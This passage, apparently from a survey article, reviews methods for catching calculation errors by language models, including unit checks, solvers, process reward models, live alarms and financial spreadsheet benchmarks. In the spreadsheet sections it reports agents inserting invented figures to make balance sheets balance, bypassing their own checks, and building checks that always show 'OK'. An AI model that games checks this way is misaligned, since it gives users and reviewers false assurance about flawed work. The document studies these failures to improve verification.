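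Checking dimensions also can't distinguish every kind of quantity. The gray and the sievert are both a joule per kilogram, but the gray measures the absorbed dose of radiation and the sievert adjusts that dose for biological harm. Nusrat's grading program has to treat them as different quantities.

It is hard to say how common unit errors are. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports that 35.7% of the errors on SciBench were off by a factor of more than 100, and attributes them to units or exponents. In its example, one value is 2.6 and the other is $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$. A length of 2.6 ångströms is $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ meters, so some of the answers counted as errors may only be in a different unit.

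An outside check is useful because models don't always notice unit errors in their own working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mistakes into partial solutions and found that models often rechecked after an arithmetic error, but frequently continued from a unit error without mentioning it. This result is tentative because many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

Unit checks may also help newer models less. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system that searches for scaling laws, a model first assigns units to the variables. Letting the model revise its units after a dimension check raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini.

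To compare values in different units, a checker has to convert them. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) tested a rule that compares numbers and units in different language versions of farm machinery manuals. The rule caught every inserted number and unit error but also raised false alarms on 38% of harmless edits, such as adding a thousands separator or spelling a unit differently. The trained classifier in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) classified only 36.5% of test cases correctly when the same value appeared in different units. Training on examples generated by a rule-based unit program raised its accuracy to 98.2%.

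### Translating the question

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and determines whether they can all be true at once. For the company's margin $m$, the list could be

$$p = 90 + 40, \qquad r = 900 + 100, \qquad m \cdot r = p, \qquad |m - 0.25| \le 0.005.$$

The first three constraints make $m$ equal to 0.13, which contradicts the last one, so the solver rejects the reported 25%. But if a language model writes the constraints and mistranslates the question as $m = (0.10 + 0.40)/2$, the solver accepts 25%, because it checks only whether the constraints are consistent with each other, not whether they match the question.

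This translation gap causes errors in practice. *VeriFin* uses a solver called Z3, and Hall and colleagues found that the system rejected some correct answers because of translation errors. In one case, it checked an answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. In another, it treated the value of property and equipment after depreciation as the value before depreciation, then made an unnecessary adjustment.

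Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, cite an earlier test in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 statements perfectly into formal language. They also cite evidence that rewording a statement without changing its meaning can change the translation. *VerityMath* (2023) had models add simple unit checks to their own programs, and warns that the units in those checks may also be wrong.

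*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) suggests that software could take over checking equations for many mathematics problems. Testing whether an answer uses every condition in the question may be harder to automate, because conditions in ordinary language are hard to formalize. A discount that applies only to some customers, for example, is easy to overlook both when answering and when writing the constraints.

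Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that rules written by a language model should be formally validated before anyone relies on them. Storing approved formulas in advance avoids part of the problem, but the system must still choose the right formula and fill in the right figures.

### Reporting the verdict

A correct verdict can still get lost in the final text. Suppose a user asks whether the reported 25% is right, and the solver correctly finds that it isn't. A language model then writes the reply, and it can go wrong in two ways:

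- "The check failed. The reported margin is correct."
- "The check passed. The reported margin is correct."

A monitor that compares only the reported check result with the solver's verdict accepts the reply that correctly says the check failed. A monitor that checks only whether a reply is self-consistent accepts the one that says the check passed. Huang and Deng prove that, for yes-or-no questions, only comparing the stated conclusion with the true verdict catches every mismatch. The proof assumes that the translation and the solver's verdict are right.

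They also show that any system able to make this comparison can replace the model's conclusion with the correct one. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest solution is therefore to have software print the verdict and let the model write only the explanation.

Answers in prose are harder to check. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 for the effect of lower interest rates on Citibank's pension expense, then reported an increase of $6 million. Another agent found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority. Rules could catch both mistakes, since a negative change is a decrease and a majority is more than half. But to apply them, the checker has to work out which number each sentence refers to, and it can get that translation wrong too.

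## Scoring each reasoning step

The solution behind the 25% margin passes an algebra check at every step:

1. Segment A's margin is 90/900 = 10%.
2. Segment B's margin is 40/100 = 40%.
3. The company's margin is (10% + 40%)/2 = 25%.

A person who understands margins would accept the first two steps and reject the third. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labeled examples to make such judgments. It gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates whether the step is correct. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole answer.

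Training on feedback about each step is called process supervision. According to *Apodex Discovery* (2026), researchers compared it with feedback on final answers in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that it produced much better checkers of mathematical solutions. Lightman and colleagues also released their step labels as a dataset called PRM800K, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

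### Where the labels come from

People can label steps by hand, but this is slow and expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method. A model receives the solution up to step $t$ and finishes it $N$ times. The label is the share of these continuations whose answer $a_i$ matches the known correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{label}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a^*).$$

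If six of eight continuations from step 2 reach 13%, that step gets a label of 0.75. If all eight continuations from step 3 keep the 25%, step 3 gets a label of 0.

The method can mislabel steps when the model that writes the continuations repeats an error. If the model always takes a plain average, every continuation ends with the wrong answer of 25%, so steps 1 and 2 get a label of 0 even though they are correct. A faulty step can also get a high label if the model often corrects the mistake in its continuations.

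*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared PRMs trained on sampled continuations, on a language model's judgments and on human labels. The PRM trained on sampled continuations appeared good at choosing answers but was poor at detecting a wrong step behind a right answer. Apart from the two PRMs released with the paper, every open PRM in the comparison detected the error in fewer than half of such solutions.

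Running code can supply some of the labels. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models solve science questions with code and web searches. They ran each piece of code and labeled the step wrong if the code crashed or took more than 300 seconds. They put the remaining steps through the sampling method and had a language model judge how the solution used its tools. Code that wrongly averages two margins runs without an error, so only the sampling and the judge could catch the mistake.

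### Training the judge

A discriminative PRM outputs a number for each step. In Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-PRM*, the system inserts a marker after every step, and a small classifier reads the PRM's activations at each marker. This resembles an activation probe on an observer model. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $p_t$ the PRM's probability that the step is correct, training reduces the loss

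$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y_t\log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

If the averaging step has a label of 0 and the PRM gives it a probability of 0.9, the step adds 2.30 to the sum. A probability of 0.1 would add only 0.11.

A generative PRM writes its verdict as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one version that writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and another that explains each verdict first. The score can be the probability of a positive verdict, as in P(True), but here the model has been trained to check solutions. A generative PRM can also write code and read the result. For example, the verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) can call Python up to three times while checking a solution.

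### Choosing an answer or raising an alarm

Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of the margin solution 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. A system that averages the scores gets 0.65 and could accept the solution, while one that uses the minimum gets 0.05 and would probably reject it.

In best-of-N selection, the system samples $N$ solutions and returns the one with the highest combined score. A monitor instead flags the answer if its score is too low. If all eight solutions give the same wrong answer of 25%, selection can't help, but a monitor can still flag the answer if the PRM gives the averaging step a low score. Most published PRM results measure best-of-N selection, so they provide little evidence of how well PRMs detect these unanimous errors.

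### PRMs on table questions

Many PRMs were trained on mathematics problems, where nearly all the given information is relevant, but a table contains many entries that are irrelevant to the question. In *TATTOO*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general PRM detects when a model uses the wrong entries. They took 500 responses in which a model had copied out part of a table, and replaced the copied entries with random ones from the same table. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B gave nearly the same distribution of scores to both versions. If it had checked whether the entries fitted the question, it should have scored the random ones much lower. The test covered only this PRM, though it was among the strongest in the study.

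Zou and colleagues then had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each TableBench question 32 times and used the same PRM to choose one of the answers. Experts sorted 500 of the wrong answers the PRM chose.

| What went wrong | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving table entries | 47.7% | Wrong row or column, wrong unit, only some entries included in a total |
| Working with the entries | 34.3% | Miscalculation, double counting, wrong grouping |
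| Reasoning without the table | 12.0% | Logical errors, contradictions |
| Other | 6.0% | Missing context, wrong output format |

Retrieval errors in this table include some aggregation errors. Totals that left out relevant entries made up 9.6% of the 500 errors, and miscalculations another 11.2%, so at least a fifth were calculation errors. The shares don't show which errors the PRM is worst at detecting, because the experts sorted only the errors it missed. Retrieval errors may be the largest group because the answering model makes the most of them.

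The general PRM missed one error that is almost the same as the mistake in the margin example. A model had to average a racing driver's podium finishes over all team-seasons. It averaged within each year first, getting 1, 6, 0 and 1, then averaged those four numbers to get 2. This gives a year with three entries the same weight as a year with one. If 2009 and 2010 had one entry each, the correct average is 11/7, or about 1.6.

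Zou and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the distance between the step that copies entries and the step that uses them. A model may copy the entries in its first step and use them in its eighth, but both the model and the PRM rely mostly on nearby steps. Repeating the copied entries directly before the step that uses them improved the PRM's choices.

### Training a PRM to use tools

The researchers then built their own PRM, TaTToo, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They collected solutions to table questions from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1, then used language models to judge the steps and explain the verdicts. Wherever an explanation included a table lookup or a calculation, the researchers replaced it with a tool call and its result. This produced about 60,000 training examples.

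TaTToo first learned to imitate these examples. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded each verdict by

$$s = \mathbb{1}(\hat r = r) + \lambda_{\text{cal}}\log p + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\,u.$$

The first term is 1 if the verdict $\hat r$ matches the label $r$. In the second, $p$ is the probability the PRM gives to the correct label. In the third, $u$ is 1 if the explanation correctly uses a tool's output and 0 if it doesn't. The main results use weights of 0.8 and 1. With these weights, a correct verdict with $p = 0.9$ earns 0.92 without a tool and 1.92 with correct tool use, so good tool use counts as much as reaching the right verdict.

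The table shows the accuracy of the answers each method chose from 32 samples. The first three columns are parts of TableBench, and MMQA has questions that need several tables.

| Method | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis | WikiTable-Questions | MMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.5% | 77.4% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.5% | 77.4% | 26.6% | 69.7% | 27.3% |
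| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 75.3% | 79.8% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| TaTToo (8B) | 78.1% | 82.0% | 34.3% | 74.9% | 30.5% |

TaTToo beat a PRM nine times its size by 2 to 3 points on every test set. Part of this lead may come from familiar material, since some of its training questions came from WikiTableQuestions and from a training set published with TableBench. It led by 1.9 points on MMQA, which isn't among its listed training sources.

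Without the reward for tool use, accuracy on the three parts of TableBench fell to 74.6%, 76.3% and 30.3%, below the 72-billion-parameter PRM on each. This is strong evidence that tools matter, but it doesn't show how accurate a PRM would be without them, because the version without the reward had learned to call tools in the first stage and presumably still did.

### What running code adds

*Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (Tang, Zhou and Mesgar, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. Its process reward model analyzes a step in words, writes and runs Python code to check it, and then gives a verdict. The researchers could therefore compare the model's verdicts before and after it ran the code.

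They trained the PRM on solutions to questions from WikiTableQuestions and TabFact. For the test, they labeled 1,916 steps by hand. Some of these steps came from SciTab and from CRT, a set of complex questions about Wikipedia tables, and the PRM hadn't trained on either set. The table shows how often each checker judged a step correctly.

| Checker | WikiTable-Questions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
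|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM (7B), before code | 80.99% | 80.29% | 71.58% | 75.00% |
| PRM (7B), after code | 91.38% | 90.13% | 77.58% | 84.93% |
| PRM (32B), before code | 84.79% | 87.50% | 79.80% | 80.92% |
| PRM (32B), after code | 93.71% | 94.72% | 83.22% | 85.71% |
| Prompted language model (32B) | 90.29% | 88.56% | 81.60% | 84.82% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because 1,366 of the steps were correct and a checker that accepted every step would score 71% overall. Code still improved accuracy by a large margin. On WikiTableQuestions, it cut the smaller PRM's wrong verdicts by more than half. The 7-billion-parameter PRM with code also beat the 32-billion-parameter one without code on every set except CRT.

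Taking a second look at the step in extra text doesn't by itself explain the gain. Two other 7-billion-parameter PRMs wrote longer analyses without running any code, and neither scored above about 81% on WikiTableQuestions.

Tang and colleagues examined 60 steps where the verdicts with and without code differed. The verdict with code was right in 43 and wrong in 17. Code helped with counts, sums, comparisons with a threshold, and finding particular cells. It did harm when the program printed most of the table and left the PRM to find the relevant part, or when it counted the header as a row and read the wrong line. The checker can therefore also make selection errors. Running code made checking take about two to three times as long.

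### Why the mean of the step scores misleads

Gains in step scoring led to much smaller gains in final-answer accuracy. The next table shows the accuracy when the answer is taken from the solution with the highest mean step score out of eight.

| Method | WikiTable-Questions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.9% | 88.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% |
| PRM with code (7B) | 66.1% | 90.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
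| PRM trained on text only (32B) | 67.5% | 91.9% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| PRM with code (32B) | 68.9% | 92.4% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Perfect choice | 82.5% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 88.4% |

The smaller PRM beat majority voting on the familiar sets but lost to it on the unfamiliar ones. The larger PRM also lost most of its advantage on the unfamiliar sets, finishing slightly behind majority voting on CRT and about a point ahead on SciTab. Code improved the larger PRM's chosen answers by at most 1.4 points over those of a text-only PRM of the same size. The last row shows that none of the eight solutions was right on 17.5% of the WikiTableQuestions items, so no selection method could have chosen a correct answer for them.

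Tang and colleagues place much of the blame on using the mean step score, which gives every step the same weight. In one of their examples, a model has to count the racing teams with at least three drivers. It goes through the teams correctly in seven steps, then lists five qualifying teams in the eighth but reports four. Perfectly accurate step scores would be seven ones and a zero, so the wrong answer would still get a mean of 0.875. More correct steps would raise the mean further. Aggregation errors are especially easy to miss this way, because a long sum or count can have many correct entries and only one wrong total.

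A right answer can also get a low mean. In another example, a model compares a candidate's lead in two opinion polls. It reads figures from the wrong polls and calculates the lead over the wrong rival, so four of its five steps are wrong, but it still names the right poll. If every step were scored correctly, the mean would be 0.2. Using the lowest step score instead of the mean would catch the error in the example of the miscounted teams, but it would give this answer an even lower score.

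Such harmless errors were common on the unfamiliar sets. Tang and colleagues reviewed 100 solutions from each set and found a correct step following a wrong one in 14 of the WikiTableQuestions solutions and 50 of the SciTab solutions. In mathematics, later steps usually depend on earlier ones, but a step that reads a new column of a table may not.

Giving more weight to the final steps raised the accuracy of the larger PRM's choices by 3.6 points on WikiTableQuestions, 1.1 on TabFact, 4.6 on CRT and 2.7 on SciTab. With these gains added to its scores in the table, the larger PRM would beat majority voting on all four datasets. How a system combines step scores can therefore matter more for the answer than whether the PRM runs code.

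*Fin-PRM* adds a separate score for the whole solution to the mean of the step scores. Zhu and colleagues found that using step scores alone always led to worse answers, and that weighting the two scores about equally worked best. Relying too heavily on the overall score favored solutions that looked plausible but contained a serious error.

### A live alarm on mathematics

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used PRM scores to stop a model while it was still writing. The alarm goes off at the first step whose score falls below a threshold, which is the same as monitoring the lowest score so far. They tested this on problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which doesn't run code.

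To set the threshold, the operator needs solutions already graded as right or wrong and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate $\varepsilon$, the share of correct solutions that the alarm may stop. If the alarm would stop $k$ of $n$ correct solutions in the graded sample, the simpler of two methods picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 99 correct solutions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the alarm may stop at most nine of them. The false alarm rate on new questions is then at most 10% on average, if they resemble the graded ones. A stricter method gives a guarantee that holds for nearly every graded sample, but it requires a lower threshold and misses more errors.

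Both methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits, but their power (the share of wrong solutions they stopped) depended heavily on the signal. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the PRM stopped more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the lowest token log-probability in each step stopped only about 50%.

On average, the model had written about half its steps before a correct alarm. More complex monitors, which combine the scores of all steps so far, caught more errors, but caught them later. The PRMs themselves may account for part of this delay, since *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that they tend to identify a wrong step late.

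A 30% false alarm rate suits a weak model better than a strong one. Out of 1,000 Mistral solutions, 740 are wrong, and the alarm would stop about 666 of them and 78 correct ones. If the same rates applied to 1,000 Claude Haiku solutions, the alarm would stop 90 wrong ones and 270 correct ones, so only a quarter of the alarms would be justified.

A fixed threshold also causes more false alarms on longer solutions. If each correct step has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others, the alarm stops 18% of correct solutions with ten steps and 55% of those with 40.

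Reasoning models are also difficult to monitor because they often make a mistake and then correct it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested PRMs on solutions without errors and on solutions in which the model corrected its own errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly judged whether the solution was right 98% of the time on the first group and 88% on the second. The accuracy of an older PRM, Math-Shepherd, fell from 79% to 27%. An alarm that stops the model at the first low score prevents it from correcting itself.

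### PRMs for finance and science

*Fin-PRM* was trained on 3,000 solutions to problems from CFLUE, a Chinese set of multiple-choice finance questions. Its labels combine three scores: the share of eight continuations that reach the right answer, a language model's rating of the step, and the same model's checks of the step's procedure and facts. No program checks the arithmetic. The highest of the three scores gets the most weight. If no continuation reaches the right answer but the language model rates the step 0.9 and passes it on both checks, the combined score is 0.80, above the 0.5 needed for a positive label. A step with a wrong formula could therefore be labeled correct in the training data if the language model misses the error.

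On CFLUE, with 16 solutions per question, the answers *Fin-PRM* selected were about 5 points more accurate than those chosen by majority vote. A general mathematics PRM became less accurate than the majority vote as the number of solutions grew. Training on finance helped, but CFLUE mainly tests financial knowledge, so the gain doesn't show that the PRM detects calculation errors. Zhu and colleagues also used Fin-PRM as a reward in training a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.8% on FinQA, but they didn't measure how often the PRM detected wrong calculations on that benchmark.

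*Sci-PRM* uses tools to make its labels but runs none when it scores a solution. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because scientific software can take one to five minutes per run. The PRM therefore has to predict whether the code works and whether the solution uses its result properly. GPT-5-mini was much worse at judging steps that called a tool than other steps, while *Sci-PRM* stayed accurate on both. Scoring with the PRM is faster than running the tool, but it lacks the tool's exact arithmetic.

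Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, score every token instead of dividing a solution into steps. Their detector was trained only on mathematics but beat GPT-4.1 at locating errors in answers to FinQA and GPQA questions. It was less reliable when a different model wrote the answers. On one set of mathematics problems, its F1 score for locating errors fell from 65 on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the solutions used in training, to 41 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so errors that both models miss are counted as correct text.

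### How much the judge contributes and how much the tool

Trained and prompted judges can find many calculation errors without a tool. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, measured how often a checker identified the first wrong step in a solution. Some solutions contained ordinary mistakes, and others came from models that someone had deliberately misled. The last column gives the range across four language models prompted with a list of possible error types.

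| Type of error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 70% | 62–92% |
| Logical fallacy | 82% | 68–100% |
| Contradiction between steps | 94% | 72–96% |
| Condition left out | 22% | 34–50% |

GPT-4o found 62% of the calculation errors with this prompt but only 8% with one that asked about factual consistency. Detection also depends on the solutions being checked. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that most models recognized calculation errors in long reasoning texts better than other types of error. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of only 36% on calculation errors, and one 8-billion-parameter PRM had only 22%.

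All the checkers were worst at detecting that a solution had left out a condition, which is close to what an unweighted average does.

For sums, counts and lookups, code helps more than a larger judge does. On WikiTableQuestions, adding code to the smaller PRM raised step accuracy by 10.4 points, while switching to the larger PRM without code raised it by 3.8. But on CRT, code added 6.0 points and the larger PRM added 8.2, possibly because CRT's complex questions depend more on choosing the right operation. Fixed rules can also score some steps without a trained judge. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses such rules to reward steps, for example by testing whether an equation holds.

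Catching a wrong formula still depends on the PRM, because the code exposes the 25% margin only if the PRM uses the right formula to write it. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Schirmer and colleagues report separate results for errors that the model repeats in every sample, so their gains may come mostly from slips that resampling would also have revealed. An operator can test this by collecting such repeated errors and counting how many the PRM flags with and without code.

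## Errors seen in professional tasks, competitions and pilots

A benchmark question usually has one numerical answer. At work, a model may have to build a spreadsheet with thousands of linked cells, where one wrong formula near the top changes most of the numbers below it. Studies of such work show which mistakes occur, but most have no control group, so they can't show whether a check reduced the number of errors.

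*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, reports typical errors. ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity scored the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. One prompt told the models to calculate 12 measures per company and combine them with fixed weights. In one case the weighted score should have been 0.56, but the model reported 0.71. Some averages of two measures were higher or lower than both of them, which is impossible. When the researchers asked for a correction, the models often replied confidently but kept the mistake.

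Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because these depend on the prompt and the model. They write that arithmetic had improved by January 2026, though calculation errors still occurred. Such observations can suggest a check that takes little compute, such as rejecting any average outside the range of its inputs, but they don't show how many errors it would catch.

The study compared results with and without a person reviewing and correcting the models' work. Portfolios based on the scores beat the market by 3.0% a month with corrections and 2.2% without. But the models predicted about the same share of stocks correctly either way (57.1% and 57.9%), and ten months of returns are too few to credit the difference to better calculations.

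### Spreadsheets that only look finished

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 25 financial models, such as company valuations and plans for debt-funded takeovers. Experts graded ten of them, along with versions that people had built in 18.3 hours on average. The people scored 77.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. The graders thought six of Opus's ten spreadsheets, two of GPT-5.4's and one of the people's would take longer to repair than to rebuild from scratch.

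Both agents were good at finding figures in company filings but much worse at turning them into working formulas. They often typed a fixed number where a formula belonged. If the cell for the two-segment company's margin contains only "25%", a reviewer can't see that the figure came from a plain average, and it stays at 25% when revenue changes. Other formulas combined unrelated quantities or used figures from the wrong period.

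Some of the spreadsheets also mixed invented values with real ones. In several cases, the agents made a balance sheet balance by adding an implausible figure. A symbolic check that assets equal liabilities plus equity would then pass. The agents did little checking of their own and sometimes bypassed the checks they had included.

Krumdick and colleagues describe these failures without counting them, so the study doesn't show how many of the wrong numbers were calculation errors. Even with a detailed scoring guide, a language model that graded the same work gave the agents higher scores than the experts did. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.62, compared with 0.20 without the detailed guide.

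### From arithmetic to setting up the calculation

Later models still make many mistakes on long spreadsheet tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agents, including versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on building 101 spreadsheets from scratch. The most accurate agent got the numbers right 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks.

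An attempt fails if any of its answers is wrong, so these figures aren't error rates per number. One task has 130 questions. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would answer all 130 correctly in only 27% of attempts.

The researchers sorted every attempt with a wrong number by its main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary every two weeks |
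| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a gross profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No plausibility check | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, but only 52% among the eight weaker agents. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer mistakes in building and delivering the spreadsheet, but they didn't misread fewer instructions or show better judgment. So their remaining errors are mostly in how they set up the calculation. Many of these are still calculation errors. For example, an agent that pays a monthly salary twice a month starts with the right salary and multiplies correctly, but uses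 the wrong operation.

This pattern arises partly because a spreadsheet does the adding and multiplying. The study also compares strong and weak agents at one point in time, so it is only indirect evidence of how errors have changed between model generations.

Poeltl and colleagues recorded one attempt per agent and task, so they can't tell whether an agent would repeat its mistake. But seven agents made the same mistake, reporting a balance of $933.6 million when the question asked for the cash-flow movement, which was $26.4 million. An operator who trusted an answer because several agents agreed on it could have accepted the wrong figure. The question may have been easy to misread, although the researchers had revised the instructions to remove ambiguities.

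Two other benchmarks point to errors that occur before the arithmetic. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 questions from professionals about workbooks and data files. The best performer, Gemini 4 Argon, met every grading criterion in only 38.3% of attempts. This result overstates how often it would fail in ordinary work, because the professionals chose tasks on which AI models had already failed.

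Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts in detail, and in each one the agent had missed evidence in the file. In one, the agent had to list tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause the tenant could use. It found six of the nine and left out the three that qualified only because of a break clause. The total rent for that list would be too low even if the arithmetic were perfect, and recalculating it from the same list would give the same wrong total. Four cases can't show how common missed evidence is, particularly since 29 of the 70 tasks require multi-step calculations.

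An analysis in *SpreadsheetBench 2* found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed mainly because it hadn't inspected the workbook enough or had changed the wrong cells. Claude Code classified the failures, so the categories are less reliable than ones from expert reviewers.

### Checks that pass whatever the answer

The agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested usually added checks to their spreadsheets, but many of these checks couldn't detect a wrong method. In one spreadsheet, GPT-6 Astra forecast each value as the average of the past five years' values, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of them, which is true of any average.

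Other checks failed because of how the agents summarized them. One spreadsheet displayed "OK" if no cell contained "FAIL". A check that crashed produced an error code instead, so the summary still showed "OK". The researchers found similar false reassurances in dozens of workbooks.

Fable 5.1 was the model most likely to compare its results with outside figures, such as a plausible range for a profit margin. This could expose an error that passes all the internal checks, if the error is large enough. The 25% margin reported for the two-segment company would look wrong against a range of 5% to 20%, but not against a range of 5% to 30%. The study doesn't measure how many errors such comparisons caught.

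### How a judge can change the number of calculation errors

The share of errors classed as calculation errors can depend on who grades the answers. One task in the FinReason Cup 2026 competition used company filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its meaning and period. In each of 680 cases, a system had to give the value the company reported and the value that the rest of the filing implied, such as the sum of the figure's parts.

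Grading stops at the first failure. A wrong reported value counts as an extraction error, whether or not the calculated value is right. If the judge accepts the reported value but rejects the calculated one, it records a calculation error. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the organizers' published results for one simple baseline under two judges, a program that compares numbers and the official judge, which is a language model.

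| Result | Program | Official judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 216 | 225 |
| Invalid format | 0 | 1 |
| Extraction error | 74 | 27 |
| Calculation error | 390 | 427 |

The official judge recorded 47 fewer extraction errors and 37 more calculation errors for the same baseline. This could happen if it accepted some wrong inputs. Suppose a system must extract a company's reported total profit, which is 135, and add up its segment profits, which come to 130. The system reads last year's column by mistake, adds those segments correctly, and answers 120 and 115. A judge that rejects the 120 records an extraction error. A judge that wrongly accepts it then compares 115 with 130 and records a calculation error, even though the addition was right.

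The organizers say instead that the official judge recognized correct numbers written in another format. If so, the fault was in the program, which recorded real calculation errors as extraction errors. The published totals fit both explanations.

Beskorovainyi, who also entered the competition, found stronger evidence in the results of the two joint winners. One of the three rules behind the task flags values that shouldn't be negative. In all 110 practice cases for this rule, the correct calculated value was just the reported value with its sign reversed. Each winner got 14 cases under this rule wrong in the final test. One winner made only three errors in the whole test that weren't calculation errors, so at least 11 of its 12 calculation errors must have come from these 14 cases. For the other winner, it was at least 12 of 13.

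If the test cases followed the same pattern as the practice cases, almost none of the winners' calculation errors were wrong sums. The systems either chose the wrong figure from the filing or added up its parts when they should have reversed the sign. The second mistake is a calculation error in the broad sense, because it uses the wrong operation, but a calculator wouldn't prevent it.

Other error breakdowns can have the same problem. Wang's sorting rule for FinQA, for example, can record a calculation error when the model wrote down the right inputs but then used a different figure. In the spreadsheet study, a missing loan payment could count as a misreading or as faulty construction. Small differences between studies in the share of calculation errors therefore mean little unless the studies sorted errors the same way.

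Beskorovainyi suggests measuring calculation errors only among cases with the right input. For the baseline, the program accepted the input in 606 cases and found calculation errors in 390 of them (64%). The official judge accepted the input in 652 cases and found calculation errors in 427 (65%). As shares of all 680 cases, the rates are further apart, at 57% and 63%. The adjusted rate can still include cases where the official judge accepted a wrong input.

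### A pilot with financial analysts

Guo and colleagues tried *FinGround* with 24 analysts at a financial firm for four weeks. The system recomputes calculated values. The analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 company filings and reported 27 errors that the system had missed. About 15 of these (56%) involved calculated values whose inputs the system hadn't retrieved.

The paper gives a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 out of 1,847 is 1.5%. A rate of 3.8% would require a total of about 710, which the paper doesn't define. It might be the number of answers the system partly rewrote, since it did this for about 38% of queries in a speed test, and 38% of 1,847 is 702. But a miss rate should be a share of all real errors, which nobody counted.

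The 27 errors also include only those that analysts noticed. If they noticed half, the system missed 54. Guo and colleagues warn that analysts who trust the system may check less carefully, which would make missed errors harder to count. They describe the pilot as uncontrolled and its results as qualitative.

The pilot is more useful as evidence of where recomputation fails. Calculated values made up at most 28% of the errors in the researchers' benchmark, but over half of the 27 misses in the pilot. That is a small sample, though, and the pilot's questions may have differed from the benchmark's. An operator could have the system flag every calculated number it fails to recompute, but this would cause more false alarms.

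To find out whether the system reduces errors, the firm could have applied it to a random half of the questions. Someone who didn't know which half an answer came from could then have checked a sample from each.

There is less evidence from products in regular use. Guo and colleagues planned to put *FinGround* into production in the third quarter of 2026, but their paper predates that. XBRL US, which supports the filing format, already publishes open rules that run similar checks on the filings themselves and flag totals that don't match their parts. These rules test what companies report, so they don't catch a language model misusing a correct filing.

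### What each check costs

Guo and colleagues used the same test to measure four ways of checking financial answers. The delay is the time within which 95% of queries finished, and F1 covers errors of all types.

| Check | Cost per query | Delay | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM, a groundedness classifier | $0.001 | 2.1 s | 76 |
| FinGround with its small trained model | $0.003 | 3.8 s | 91 |
| FinGround with GPT-4o as the checker | $0.047 | 8.2 s | 95 |
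| SelfCheckGPT, agreement with five samples | $0.062 | 12.4 s | 73 |

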